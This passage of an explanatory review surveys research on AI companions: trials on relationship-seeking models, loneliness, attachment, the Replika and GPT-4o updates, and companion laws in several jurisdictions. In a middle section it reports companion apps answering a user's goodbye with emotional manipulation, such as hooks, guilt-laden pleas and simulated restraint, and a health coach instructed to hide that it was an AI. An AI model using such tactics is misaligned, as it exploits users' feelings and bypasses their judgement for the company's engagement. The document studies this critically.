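The multiplier λ sets how strongly the model seeks a relationship with the user. At 0 the model behaves as usual, at +1 it seeks a relationship as strongly as the researchers allowed, and at −1 it avoids one. The setting changes the model's internal numbers, so a user can't easily undo it the way she can talk a chatbot out of its written instructions. The researchers made five versions of Llama 3.1, an openly available model, and checked with 297 people that the warmth rose in even steps and that the replies still made sense.

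They then randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to chat with one of the versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some discussed personal and emotional matters, and others discussed government policy. For some, the model could also draw on their earlier chats. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

The researchers wanted to know whether liking and wanting diverge. In addiction research, liking is the pleasure a person gets from something, and wanting is the drive to go back to it. The two usually rise and fall together, but a smoker can crave cigarettes he no longer enjoys.

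In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions as more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones by 11 points on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the lead had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had come to find the relationship-avoiding versions more engaging. They never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful.

However, some signs of wanting were stronger in people who had used the friendlier versions. They were 6 points sadder when conversations ended and 6 points more interested in seeking AI companionship in future. Sadness rose over the month with every version, though slightly faster with the friendlier ones. The rise came mainly in the last week, when people knew their daily chats were about to stop, so it looks more like a reaction to the chats ending than a craving that built up steadily. People also felt less understood as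 the month went on.

At the end of the month-long study, people could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. After a single conversation, about 28% did, which is half the odds. This suggests that people say goodbye out of more than ordinary politeness after a month of contact, although the researchers hadn't randomly assigned them to the longer or the shorter study. The goodbyes are weaker evidence about warmth, because on average across the versions, people were no more likely to say goodbye to a friendly AI than to a cold one, and some users of the coldest version said goodbye and then felt worse for it.

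Kirk and colleagues also sorted people by how their own ratings moved over the month. For 23%, wanting went up while liking went down, which the researchers call a signal of "dependency formation". About a quarter of people would fall into that group if both ratings drifted at random. The comparison between versions is more informative. For every 23 people who got a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person fell into the group. When people also discussed emotional matters, it was one more for every 11. These are real differences in a large randomised trial, but they concern the direction of some ratings, and nobody checked whether these people struggled to stop using the AI.

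The extra wanting didn't come with better health, on average. After four weeks, emotional health was the same with friendly and cold versions, and the estimate rules out an average difference of more than 0.05 standard deviations in either direction. Social health, which covered loneliness and contact with others, didn't differ clearly either. People who had discussed their emotions did very slightly worse than those who had discussed policy. As in the MIT trial, these comparisons are between kinds of AI, so they don't show how a month without any chatbot would have affected people's health.

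Memory made people slightly more likely to see the AI as a friend, but it did not affect their health or how likeable they found the AI. This makes it less likely that poor memory alone explains why Sam failed to reduce the students' loneliness.

The trial also included a randomised test of belief, which most studies of human-like attribution lack. The researchers asked separately whether AI *seems* conscious and whether it really is conscious, feels emotions and experiences pleasure and pain. Most people still said no to the second question, but a month with a friendlier version raised agreement by about 5 points, while a single conversation had no clear effect. The headset experiments, in which conversations lasted a few minutes, would have missed a change like this.

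People liked the moderately friendly version best and grew most attached to it. The most effusive version put some of them off. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 had a natural friendliness of about 0.28 on their scale, not far from the 0.5 at which attachment peaked. Kirk and colleagues attribute this friendliness to companies training models on people's reactions to single conversations, when friendliness is most appealing. If they are right, a company could create this pattern without intending to make anyone dependent.

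### Twelve months of surveys

In the longest study so far, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times over twelve months. They tested whether a rise in social chatbot use predicted more loneliness later, and whether more loneliness predicted a later rise in use. Participants chose for themselves whether to use a chatbot, and no study has yet randomly assigned people to use or avoid a companion for a year.

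The results depended on how the researchers measured loneliness. With a single question about emotional isolation, people who had increased their chatbot use tended to become lonelier. With a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. Folk told 404 Media that the effects on emotional isolation were small and about the same size in both directions. The evidence that companionship chatbots make people lonelier over a year comes from one survey question, in an analysis that the researchers call exploratory.

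This design follows the same people over time, so researchers can see whether loneliness or chatbot use changed first. A single survey can show only that chatbot users are lonelier, and most people would guess that lonely people seek out chatbots.

But chatbot use can rise before loneliness without causing it. Suppose a man's closest colleague retires in March. He starts eating lunch alone and chats with an AI on his phone to pass the time. Over the summer he loses touch with the rest of the lunch group, and by September he is lonely. His surveys would show chatbot use rising first and loneliness following, even if the chatbot had no effect on him or had made the summer more bearable. Folk and Dunn tracked major events such as a breakup or a move, according to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026), so those are unlikely to explain the result. But they probably didn't track a colleague's retirement.

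The gaps of about three months between surveys also make it hard to tell whether loneliness or chatbot use increased first. If someone turns to a chatbot within days of becoming lonelier, both changes will have happened by the next survey. For reasons like these, Folk cautioned against calling the pattern a "spiral". The study does make it less plausible that chatbots gave lasting relief to most of the people who took them up. If they had, increased use should have predicted less loneliness, and it didn't on either measure.

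Researchers could better test whether companion apps affect loneliness and dependence without controlling people's use for a year. They could give a randomly chosen half of a large group a free subscription to an app, then compare everyone in the two halves, whether or not they used it. They could make a similar comparison if an app shut down in one country but not in another.

Surveys at a single moment are even weaker evidence, and their findings conflict. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that researchers in Diyi Yang's laboratory at Stanford found lower well-being among people with small social networks who turned to AI companions for emotional support. Liu, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of long-term AI virtual companion app use on users' attachment emotions*, surveyed 612 people in China and found that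 those who were more attached to a companion were less lonely and happier. Both findings could be accurate for the people who answered. Users who are disappointed by a companion tend to stop using it, so a survey of long-term users will mostly reach people who think it helps. People with few friends and a lot to confide, on the other hand, may have been unhappy long before they opened the app.

### Older people and robots with bodies

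Studies of older technology give some support to Dunn's suggestion that isolated older people might gain more than students. *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* (Satake, Costello and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 17 studies of older people without dementia who had used talking robots, voice assistants such as the Amazon Echo, chatbots or animated figures. The studies lasted from three short sessions to four months, and in half of them 18 or fewer people used the agent.

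In the ten studies that measured loneliness before and after in enough detail to combine, it fell by an average of 0.35 standard deviations of the change scores, a small to moderate improvement. Depression improved by 0.46 in nine studies, and no study found that people got worse. On the most common depression questionnaire, which has 15 questions, scores improved by an average of 1.3 points. Satake and colleagues call this modest, because a change of less than about two points on that questionnaire is hard to tell from ordinary fluctuation.

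These are changes within the groups that used an agent, since too few studies had a usable comparison group. People often join such a study when they are at a low point, and many would have felt somewhat better a few weeks later without a robot. They may also enjoy the visits from researchers. In the week with Jessie, the people who only answered questions improved by more than a typical chat achieved, so such effects can be large. The agents themselves may therefore have caused very little of the 0.35.

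Loneliness fell by 0.48 in the four studies of physical robots and by 0.27 in the six studies of agents without a robot body, but this difference is weak evidence that a body helps. The four robot studies were small, so their estimate is very imprecise. The true figure could lie anywhere between 0.02 and 0.94, a range that includes the whole plausible range for the other agents. Satake and colleagues suggest that a robot's gaze, movement and displays of feeling may encourage people to see it as a companion. In one study, some people called Hyodol, a doll-shaped robot, their grandchild.

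The robots also differed from the other agents in what they did and how they did it. Depending on the model, they sang, danced, gave reminders or led exercises, and having something to do can make a person feel less lonely. The review also provides almost no evidence about current AI, because only one of the 17 studies used an agent that ran on a language model, and that study didn't report the figures needed for the pooled results. A better test would give people the same language model in a robot and in a speaker, with the same voice and functions.

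In a study of voice assistants described in the review, people who were lonelier at the start were more likely to greet the device as they would a person, and those who greeted it tended to become less lonely later. Greeting may be a sign that someone is getting company from the device, or friendly people may both greet more and recover from loneliness faster. Greetings would be easy to count in any longer study of an AI guide.

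### Attachment, addiction or neither

People who keep returning to an AI companion for brief relief could be starting to form a bond or a bad habit. De Freitas argues that relationships with AI companions already count as attachment. Psychologists first described attachment between infants and their caregivers, and they look for four signs of it. People try to stay close to the other party (proximity maintenance), suffer when they lose it (separation distress), turn to it for comfort when upset (safe haven), and feel secure enough because of it to try things (secure base).

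De Freitas finds all four among users of AI companions and goes further, calling the companions "hyper attachment" objects. A companion replies, unlike a celebrity, and is available at any hour, unlike a friend. It also sounds as if it understands, and it rarely judges. He argues that this combination should provoke unusually strong attachment. He doesn't think attachment is bad in itself, but he worries about apps that make the bond unreliable or simulate hurt so that users feel responsible for them.

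Whether users' behaviour shows attachment depends largely on the standard of evidence. De Freitas accepts as evidence behaviour that resembles each sign of attachment. A stricter test would also rule out simpler explanations, such as habit, enjoyment or annoyance at losing a useful product.

Addiction has its own criteria, and the nearest official model is the World Health Organization's definition of gaming disorder. People with the disorder can't control how much they play, put games ahead of other interests and daily activities, and keep playing or play more despite the harm. The pattern must also seriously impair their lives, normally over at least twelve months. The table applies both sets of criteria to AI companions.

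| Criterion | Evidence so far | What would meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Attachment: staying close | Replika users talk to it daily and feel closer to it than to anyone except a family member | Users keep choosing their own companion when an equally good one is easier to reach |
| Attachment: distress at separation | Some users grieve after an update changes their companion; trial participants felt sadder as the end approached | Distress that a replacement with the same abilities doesn't relieve |
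| Attachment: safe haven | People feel less lonely right after a chat | Under stress, users seek out their own companion, and it calms them more than an unfamiliar chatbot does |
| Attachment: secure base | Students who used a wellness companion for six weeks felt more connected to their university | Users attempt harder or more frightening things when they know the companion is available |
| Addiction: loss of control | Wanting rose while liking fell for some people | Users try to cut down and repeatedly fail |
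| Addiction: priority over other things | Heavy users socialise less | Users give up sleep, work or friends in order to keep talking |
| Addiction: carrying on despite harm | Mostly individual reports | Users recognise the harm and still talk as much or more |
| Addiction: serious impairment | Small links between use and loneliness | Lasting trouble at home or work that eases when use stops |

The evidence for attachment is stronger than the evidence for addiction, but much of it doesn't show a bond with a *particular* other, which attachment requires. Jessie was a stranger to everyone who felt better after fifteen minutes with her, so their relief can't have come from a bond, although De Freitas lists it under safe haven. In one survey he cites, a third of American teenagers had chosen an AI over a person for a serious conversation. That is closer to seeking a haven, but it doesn't show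 that any one companion mattered to them. Grief after an update is better evidence, because those users still had an AI to talk to and missed the old one.

De Freitas concedes that the evidence for a secure base is the most tentative. Students with a wellness app felt more connected to their university than students who had no app, but such an app may give useful advice without being anyone's attachment figure. The "hyper" part of the claim is harder to defend. Replika users felt closer to their companion than to their friends, but not as close as to a family member, and people who choose a companion app and stay with it are hardly typical. ChatGPT's users ranked it below every human relationship they were asked about. If constant availability and validation were enough to create an unusually strong bond, they should have ranked it higher, since ChatGPT offers a good deal of both.

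These studies don't demonstrate a distinct addiction to AI companions, though the one in 23 in the steering trial is a warning sign of movement in that direction. None of the trials found that people were unable to stop, and most of the Replika trial's participants stopped using the app once they were no longer paid. But a month of short daily chats with volunteers is poorly suited to detecting an addiction that might affect one user in a thousand. Researchers would need to find people who say they can't stop, follow them for a year, and compare their accounts with records of their use. They would also need to show that the problem is the companion and not a phone habit that would shift to something else without it.

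An AI guide would make some of these tests harder to interpret. When a blind user's guide goes offline, she loses both its company and its help getting around, and a questionnaire about separation distress would not show which loss upset her. Researchers could separate the two by giving her a replacement that works just as well but has a different voice, name and manner, and seeing whether she keeps asking when the old one is coming back.

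## Companies and attached users: personality updates and messages that delay goodbye

Companies already run a rough version of that experiment whenever they change a companion that people are used to. The app, name and face stay the same, and users have to decide whether it is still the same character. Companies don't assign these users to groups at random, but many users have known their companions for months or years, far longer than the participants in any of the trials.

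### "Let's change the subject"

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Luka, the company behind the app, responded by removing erotic role-play, a paid feature, for users everywhere. About half of Replika's users were in a romantic relationship with their companion. Companions that used to flirt back now answered "let's change the subject", and users didn't know why or how long the change would last.

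De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, compared 3,072 posts from Replika's Reddit communities in the month before the update with 9,721 posts from the weeks after it. They measured grief indirectly, using both software that sorts text by tone and emotion and a list of phrases about mental health. Before the update, users wrote roughly 23 or 24 positive posts a day and about as many negative ones. Afterwards they wrote 60 positive and 141 negative posts a day. Posts containing phrases from the list rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of the total.

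The share of negative posts did not rise in the same weeks of 2022, or after a different Replika update in June 2023, so the removal very probably caused the change in tone. It's harder to tell how much the average user suffered, because the number of posts per day quadrupled and contented users had little reason to post. Software can also mislabel a complaint as sadness. When two of the researchers read 100 posts that the software had labelled sad, they found explicit sadness in 65, and in 40 the writer was sad about having lost their Replika altogether.

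In the Harvard Gazette article *Chatbot attachment issues*, Boles (2026) describes a larger study by De Freitas's team. The study covers 54,861 posts and adds a second event, OpenAI's launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, which replaced the warmer GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Comparing the 30 days before and after each change, the team found that negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Among posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, about 20% for Replika and 15% for ChatGPT also mentioned mental health.

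The larger shift at Replika fits De Freitas's view that companion apps create stronger bonds than general assistants. But Replika's users also lost something they had paid for, without warning. OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 in advance, although *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the protests, calls the withdrawal of GPT-4o abrupt. Warning people seems to help. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people felt less loss if they knew beforehand that an immersive AI conversation would end, especially if they were more attached.

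Do and colleagues also collected 30 such disruptions on 19 platforms, from shutdowns to shortened chat histories. For 19 of the disruptions, they could compare Reddit posts from the two weeks after the change with posts from the 90 days before it, using forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to account for unrelated events. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately. The rise tended to be larger when the change disrupted the relationship itself or the company did little to help users through it. An ordinary update probably does less harm than these results suggest, because the list includes only shutdowns, losses of access and other changes that users had visibly complained about.

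Half of the 30 disruptions had a safety or legal reason. Character.AI, for example, barred under-18s from open-ended chat after a 14-year-old user's suicide, and some of the teenagers it was trying to protect were very distressed to lose access. Users' grief alone therefore doesn't show that a company was wrong to make a change, though it is a better reason to object to how the company made it.

### A lost someone or a lost service

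Some of the anger at Replika was about money. Posts containing the word "refund" rose from 3 to 321, five times the number that mentioned mental health. But refund requests are easier to count than expressions of grief, and a person can want both the money and the companion back. If users had lost only a service, though, they should have reacted much as they would to losing any other app they liked.

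De Freitas and colleagues checked this with 120 Replika users, recruited with help from the company's chief executive. The users imagined losing various favourite things. They expected to be as disappointed about losing their favourite app as their Replika (75 out of 100 for each). But they expected to mourn Replika more than the app or any other technology in the survey, and only a pet scored higher (75, against 64 for Replika). These were devoted users predicting their own feelings, so the numbers may be too high. Exaggeration alone should have raised both ratings, though, so the gap between disappointment and mourning is still informative.

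Another experiment distinguished between making the service worse and changing the companion itself. Researchers asked 302 users of companion apps to imagine an update, then rate how much it had turned their companion into a different one and how much they would mourn the original.

| Imagined update | Seems a different companion (0–100) | Mourning (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 18 | 14 |
| Understands language and feelings better | 46 | 21 |
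| Talks to thousands more people and is in love with over 600 of them | 57 | 40 |

People agreed that both updates made the companion technically more capable, so a decline in quality can't explain why they mourned. De Freitas and colleagues attribute the mourning to a perceived loss of identity, but judging by their own figures, that seems to be only part of the reason. Better language made the companion seem much less like the old one, yet people hardly mourned. The update that gave the companion 600 other loves scored 12 points higher than the language update on changed identity and 19 points higher on mourning. Losing a special place in the companion's affections seems to have hurt most.

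*Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (Ru, 2026) offers a theory consistent with this. People may recognise an agent by its face, voice and movements, its usual behaviour, and its relationship with them, including their shared history. After an update, they weigh the features that remain, some more heavily than others. Ru has not tested the theory, but De Freitas and colleagues found that removing a companion's facial expressions disrupted its identity less than making it cold did. The weights could be different for a blind person who knows her guide mainly by its voice, so a developer who replaces the language model might do well to keep the voice unchanged.

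Users' attempts to save their companions also suggest that they felt they had lost more than an app. When an app called Soulmate closed, many of the 58 users in a study that Do and colleagues cite described the loss as a death and tried to recreate the companion on another platform. 姜 (2026), in *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* ("My AI lover disappeared this summer"), describes similar efforts in China, where at least two large platforms removed user-made companions on 15 July 2026. Some people copied chat histories of a million characters or more into programs on their own computers.

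Cheng Yu, who runs a hotpot restaurant in Shandong, had never told anyone about her relationship with her AI companion. She didn't try to move it, because she thought it would no longer be the same. On the last evening, it asked for her braised beef. She typed that she would be home soon, and a notice appeared saying that the agent had been deleted.

Other users in China insisted that they weren't emotionally dependent and were only defending their digital intellectual property. That may be true, but *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) points out that people who grieve for an artificial agent get none of the social recognition that mourners usually receive. It is much easier to demand a refund or one's data in public than to express grief, so some of the complaints counted as consumer complaints may come from grieving users.

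Companies could reduce the harm while still updating their companions. In another imagined update, which turned companions cold, the option to go back to the old version lowered users' mourning from 51 to 39. Replika eventually offered this option to people who had joined before February 2023. But when nothing had changed, offering it raised mourning from 8 to 16, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden change. A company also can't sensibly restore a version that it withdrew as unsafe. It could still give notice and let people say goodbye, but Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, write that no platform has yet deliberately designed such an ending.

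### Six ways to answer a goodbye

Companies have a more direct interest in when a conversation ends. Most companion apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, so they gain when a user who was about to log off stays. Many users announce that they are leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found a goodbye in 23% of conversations on Cleverbot and in 12% of the daily chats in the week-long study of Jessie, the companion that relieved loneliness. In very long conversations, the share could exceed half.

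The researchers had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with a companion and then wrote something like "I think I'll log off now". They did this 200 times on each of six popular apps and judged whether the reply used emotional pressure to prolong the chat. It did in 59% of cases on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, a wellness app, never did it. The widely quoted average of 37% leaves out Flourish, and including it lowers the average to 31%.

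The researchers then tested five of the six tactics on 1,161 adults, who chatted with Jessie for fifteen minutes and then said goodbye. Jessie answered with either a pleasant farewell or one of the five tactics, and people could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. Another 1,137 people read a single goodbye from a fictional app and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using it.

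| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average stay after the reply | Wish to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Hook: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Restraint: grabs the user by the arm | 13% | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Pressure to answer a question | 20% | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Leaving too soon: "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds | 48 |
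| Neglect: "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 seconds | 70 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies combined tactics. All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral farewell. The hook also drew an average of 3.6 further messages, compared with 0.23 after the neutral farewell. The paper presents this as a fourteenfold boost, but the ratio is so large because people almost never wrote anything after a neutral goodbye. The most effective line kept people less than a minute and a half longer. That is a small loss for one person on one evening, but the extra time is worth a lot to a company with millions of users.

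### Curiosity, anger and good manners

After leaving, people rated how curious, guilty and angry Jessie's reply had made them, and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing. Curiosity helped to explain why the hook worked. Anger helped to explain the extra messages after every tactic but not the extra time, probably because annoyed people wrote a quick retort and left. Neither guilt nor expected enjoyment helped to explain the effects. In a repeat with 1,160 people, the hook worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, so it seems to work even without much of a relationship.

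The absence of guilt is weak evidence about how attached users would feel. Jessie was a stranger, and participants had no decision to feel guilty about because the experimenters had told them when to say goodbye. De Freitas has since proposed that needy messages exploit the urge to look after someone who seems distressed. A user who leaves then loses a source of comfort and also seems to abandon someone in need. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) similarly lists a tendency to make users feel protective as a potentially harmful trait.

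If De Freitas is right, such pleas should work better on people who are more attached, and users who feel responsible for a companion should spend less time with other people. Neither prediction has been tested. Of the five lines tried on strangers to the companion, the neediest kept them in the conversation for the shortest time. This is slight evidence against the theory, but an experiment with people who have used a companion for a year could easily have a different result.

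The questionnaire also left out politeness, which may partly explain why people replied. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people wrote back after a manipulative reply. Three-quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% did it politely. One reassured a pleading Jessie and added, "You take care of yourself too". Another wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". The polite replies look like the social habit that Nass and Moon described.

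Companies have a reason to avoid the crudest lines, because readers resented them. Readers who saw the arm-grabbing or the pleading were much more inclined than those who saw the neutral reply to quit, warn other people and think the company deserved to be sued. The gap might have been even wider if the neutral reply had been friendlier than "Okay. That's all for now". But these readers were imagining an app they didn't use, and nobody has checked whether real users leave. The hook did not measurably increase any of these reactions, although readers did recognise it as more manipulative than the neutral reply, so companies can't rely on customer complaints to learn that something is wrong with it.

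The apps nevertheless used pleading and restraint about twice as often as the hook. A company that had carefully tuned its goodbyes for profit would have done the reverse. Some of the lines may come from the popular characters the researchers chatted with on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, since a character written as a possessive boyfriend will say possessive things. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether developers wrote such behaviour into the instructions or training produced it unintentionally. The answer affects how much to blame the company, but the user feels the same pressure either way.

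### A friend who says "stay a little longer"

Manipulation, as defined at the start, both exploits feelings or weaknesses and bypasses the person's judgement. The plea "I need you" fits this definition well because it appeals to pity with a claim that is doubtful at best, though the attempt failed with the person who answered "lol". Grabbing a user's arm defies her decision more than it bypasses her judgement. It might be part of the fun in a romance she set up herself, but it is no longer part of the story once she steps out of it to log off.

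The hook is the hardest to classify, because friends often say "one more thing". If the companion has something useful to tell a user, she can decide whether to hear it. If the model produces the line whenever someone says goodbye and invents something to tell them afterwards, it has kept them with a false promise. In the repeat experiment, people who got the hook were more curious than those who got a neutral farewell, but they didn't expect to enjoy staying more than the others did. People usually expect to enjoy an offer that attracts them.

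A friend who says "stay a little longer" normally wants the company, gives up part of her own evening to have it and drops the subject after a second no. Her disappointment also shows the guest how she really feels. But friends can be manipulative too, and one participant wrote on Reddit that Jessie's farewell recalled "some former 'friends'". A better test than whether the speaker is a human or a machine is whether the request would still work if the speaker gave the real reason for it. It would if the reason were "I've missed you", but probably not if it were "The app earns more if you stay".

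By this definition, an update like Replika's is not manipulation, since it didn't steer users toward anything. A company would come closer to manipulation if it took away a personality users loved and then charged them, while they were grieving, to get it back.

### What a body could add at the exit

Everyone in these farewell experiments read text. Replika already sells virtual and augmented reality as paid extras, so people attached to a companion can meet it in a headset. Headset experiments suggest several ways the companion's body might influence them, but so far they mostly demonstrate effects on attention and first impressions.

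| What the headset adds | Demonstrated | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze | People looked at a virtual health coach for half to three-quarters of the conversation | A hurt look will delay leaving |
| Distance | People keep some space around a virtual human | A figure that steps closer or blocks the way will make leaving harder |
| A familiar face | At first sight, people trusted realistic figures more in a headset than on a screen | A face the user has known for months will make a plea harder to refuse |
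| Movement data | A headset can record where its wearer looks | Software will notice that she is about to leave and learn what makes her hesitate |

The health coach's snack results don't show that a headset makes an agent more persuasive, and an agent can hold someone's attention without changing their mind.

The prediction about movement data deserves the most attention because it doesn't depend on the companion being charming. A text app usually has to wait for the user to type a goodbye, and in most conversations she never does. A headset has to track her head to draw the scene, and it often tracks her hands too. It could detect that she is reaching for the menu or has stopped looking at the companion, and the companion could speak before she has decided to leave.

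Such signals are poor evidence of what she feels, but a company that only wants longer sessions wouldn't need to know. It could test the guide's sad face, smile and step forward on thousands of users and keep whichever delayed them most, without knowing why it worked. A company could run the same trial with text, but it would learn little from users who leave without typing anything.

A body might not make much difference. Restraint provoked the most hostility even when it was only described in text, and a figure standing in the doorway might drive people away faster. Taking off a headset is also quick, and many people are glad to do it after an hour. An experiment could help settle this by giving the same farewell replies to people who had known an agent for a month, through text, a voice, a figure on a large screen or a figure in a headset. It should record both how long they stayed and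 whether they came back the next day.

A blind user who can't see her guide's sad face might still be affected by a faltering voice. It could also delay her without any emotional appeal, by taking the long way to the exit while she holds on to the guide.

### Influence the user has asked for

The same techniques can help people do what they have already decided to do. Suppose a man with high blood pressure asks a virtual coach to make sure he takes his tablets. If he says goodbye and the coach replies "before you go, one more thing", it is delaying him to help him follow his own plan. He may equally welcome a coach that looks him in the eye and asks for two more minutes of exercise. His attachment to the coach does him good if it makes him more likely to listen.

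This defence works only if he chose the goal, can change it and can get a truthful answer about why the coach is insisting. The health coach in the living room had instructions to hide that it was an AI, so it would have failed the last condition however good its advice was.

Flourish shows that a companion app can be supportive without pressuring people to stay when they say goodbye. It is a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras when the researchers tested it, but one app can't show that the business model made the difference. De Freitas would keep the features that make a companion reliable and remove the guilt appeals and abrupt updates.

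Loneliness is the difficult case because the user's goal and the company's interest look so alike. The company could say that a lonely user asked for companionship and that every extra minute provides it. She could make that claim easier to check by choosing a goal outside the app, such as having dinner with her sister twice a month. A companion that served that goal would sometimes have to end the conversation before she did.

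## Do companion laws cover an AI guide? California, New York, China and the European Union

Since 2025, legislators in several places have begun to regulate AI companions. They were mostly concerned with chatbots that teenagers and lonely adults treat as friends, but some of their definitions are broad enough to cover an AI guide that leads a blind person to a virtual fountain.

Three hypothetical products show where the definitions differ. The basic guide describes a virtual park to a blind user, answers her questions and keeps no memory of her visit. Biscuit is the same guide, but it remembers what she liked on her last visit and answers to the name she gave it. Mia is a companion chatbot that its maker sells as a friend.

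### What makes a system a companion

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, defines a companion chatbot by its abilities. To qualify, a chatbot must give "adaptive, human-like responses" in ordinary language and be "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human-like features and being able to keep up a relationship over several interactions. Bass, Berry & Sims' *California Companion Chatbot Bill*, a law firm's analysis, points out that a chatbot's purpose doesn't determine whether the law covers it, unless an exemption applies. The maker of Biscuit therefore can't avoid the law by calling it an accessibility tool. Mia clearly fits the definition, and Biscuit probably does too.

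The basic guide is harder to classify because it starts afresh on every visit. If a companion chatbot must be able to sustain a relationship, the basic guide isn't one. But the word "including" could mean that a lasting relationship is only one example of how a system can meet social needs. A funny guide might then qualify because people enjoy its company during a single visit. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* lists the lasting relationship as part of the definition. That seems the better reading, since the other would make almost any chatty program a companion.

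New York's first companion law has applied since 5 November 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), an AI companion simulates a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier sessions to personalise the conversation, asking emotional questions that the user didn't prompt, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The definition joins these with "and", so a system has to do all three. Biscuit remembers its user, but it falls outside the law if it never asks how she is feeling. Mia's maker might avoid the law by having Mia wait for users to bring up their feelings. The Future of Privacy Forum calls California's definition "slightly broader", but the difference could determine whether the law covers a guide with a memory.

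A second New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) covers any generative AI system that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs" in natural language. The definition does not require a relationship or emotional conversation, so even the basic guide is a "covered AI companion".

In China, the Cyberspace Administration and four other authorities adopted interim measures on "anthropomorphic" AI services on 10 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial intelligence authority governance in Interim Measures*. The measures took effect on 15 July, and at least two large Chinese platforms removed user-made companions on the same day. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that the final rules are narrower than the December 2025 draft and apply only to services that provide sustained emotional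 interaction. It omits the Cyberspace Administration from its list of issuers, so its other details may also be unreliable. If it is right about the scope, the measures cover Mia but probably not the basic guide. Biscuit's status would depend on whether shared jokes and remembered visits count as emotional interaction.

The European Union's AI Act doesn't define companions. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required companies to tell people when they are dealing with any AI system meant to interact with them directly. An amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed other parts of the Act, but Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) confirms that it did not change the substance of Article 50's transparency duties.

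| Rules | Basic guide | Biscuit | Mia |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Probably not covered | Probably covered | Covered |
| New York, all ages | Not covered | Covered only if it also asks about her feelings unprompted and discusses personal matters | Covered if it does all three things in the definition |
| New York, minors | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| China | Probably not covered | Unclear | Covered |
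| EU disclosure rule | Covered | Covered | Covered |

### Games, customer service and smart speakers

California exempts a video game character only if it is limited to replies about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or keep up a conversation about anything unrelated to the game. A virtual park where people meet and talk may not count as a game. Even if it did, Giddy would not qualify, because it ran on GPT-4 and could talk about almost any subject.

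A developer could qualify for the exemption by limiting Biscuit to talking about the park. But if a user told Biscuit that she wanted to die, it would have to change the subject, because it would lose the exemption if it could discuss self-harm. The law doesn't make clear whether giving her the number of a crisis line would count as discussing it.

The customer-service exemption covers a bot used "only" for customer service or a few other purposes, including technical assistance. A museum's guide would probably qualify while selling tickets, but would be unlikely to qualify while discussing the paintings. "Technical assistance" could be stretched to include assistive technology, although it normally means help with something like a frozen controller. New York's first law has a broader exemption, for systems "primarily designed and marketed" for technical assistance. The law for minors has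 a similar exemption, but only for systems that can't respond on other topics, so most guides that run on a general-purpose language model wouldn't qualify.

California also exempts stand-alone speakers that act as voice assistants, provided that they don't sustain a relationship or produce replies likely to stir emotions. Biscuit doesn't qualify because it is software in a headset. It wouldn't qualify on a stand-alone speaker either, since it would still remember the user. Neither New York law exempts speakers or video games.

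The California and New York laws do not exempt accessibility tools. A blanket exemption would be a mistake, because blind users can become attached to a guide or confide in it, as other users can. But treating these tools like any other product causes problems when the rules limit how long a guide may talk or what it may remember.

### Self-harm and the rules for children

If Biscuit counts as a companion in California, its operator may not let it talk to users without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish the details online. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many such referrals they made. New York's first law requires reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and a similar referral. These duties suit a guide fairly well,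 since users may confide in it, and they hardly interfere with its descriptions of the park.

California and New York enforce their companion laws differently. In California, an injured user can sue for actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. In New York, only the attorney general can bring a case, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

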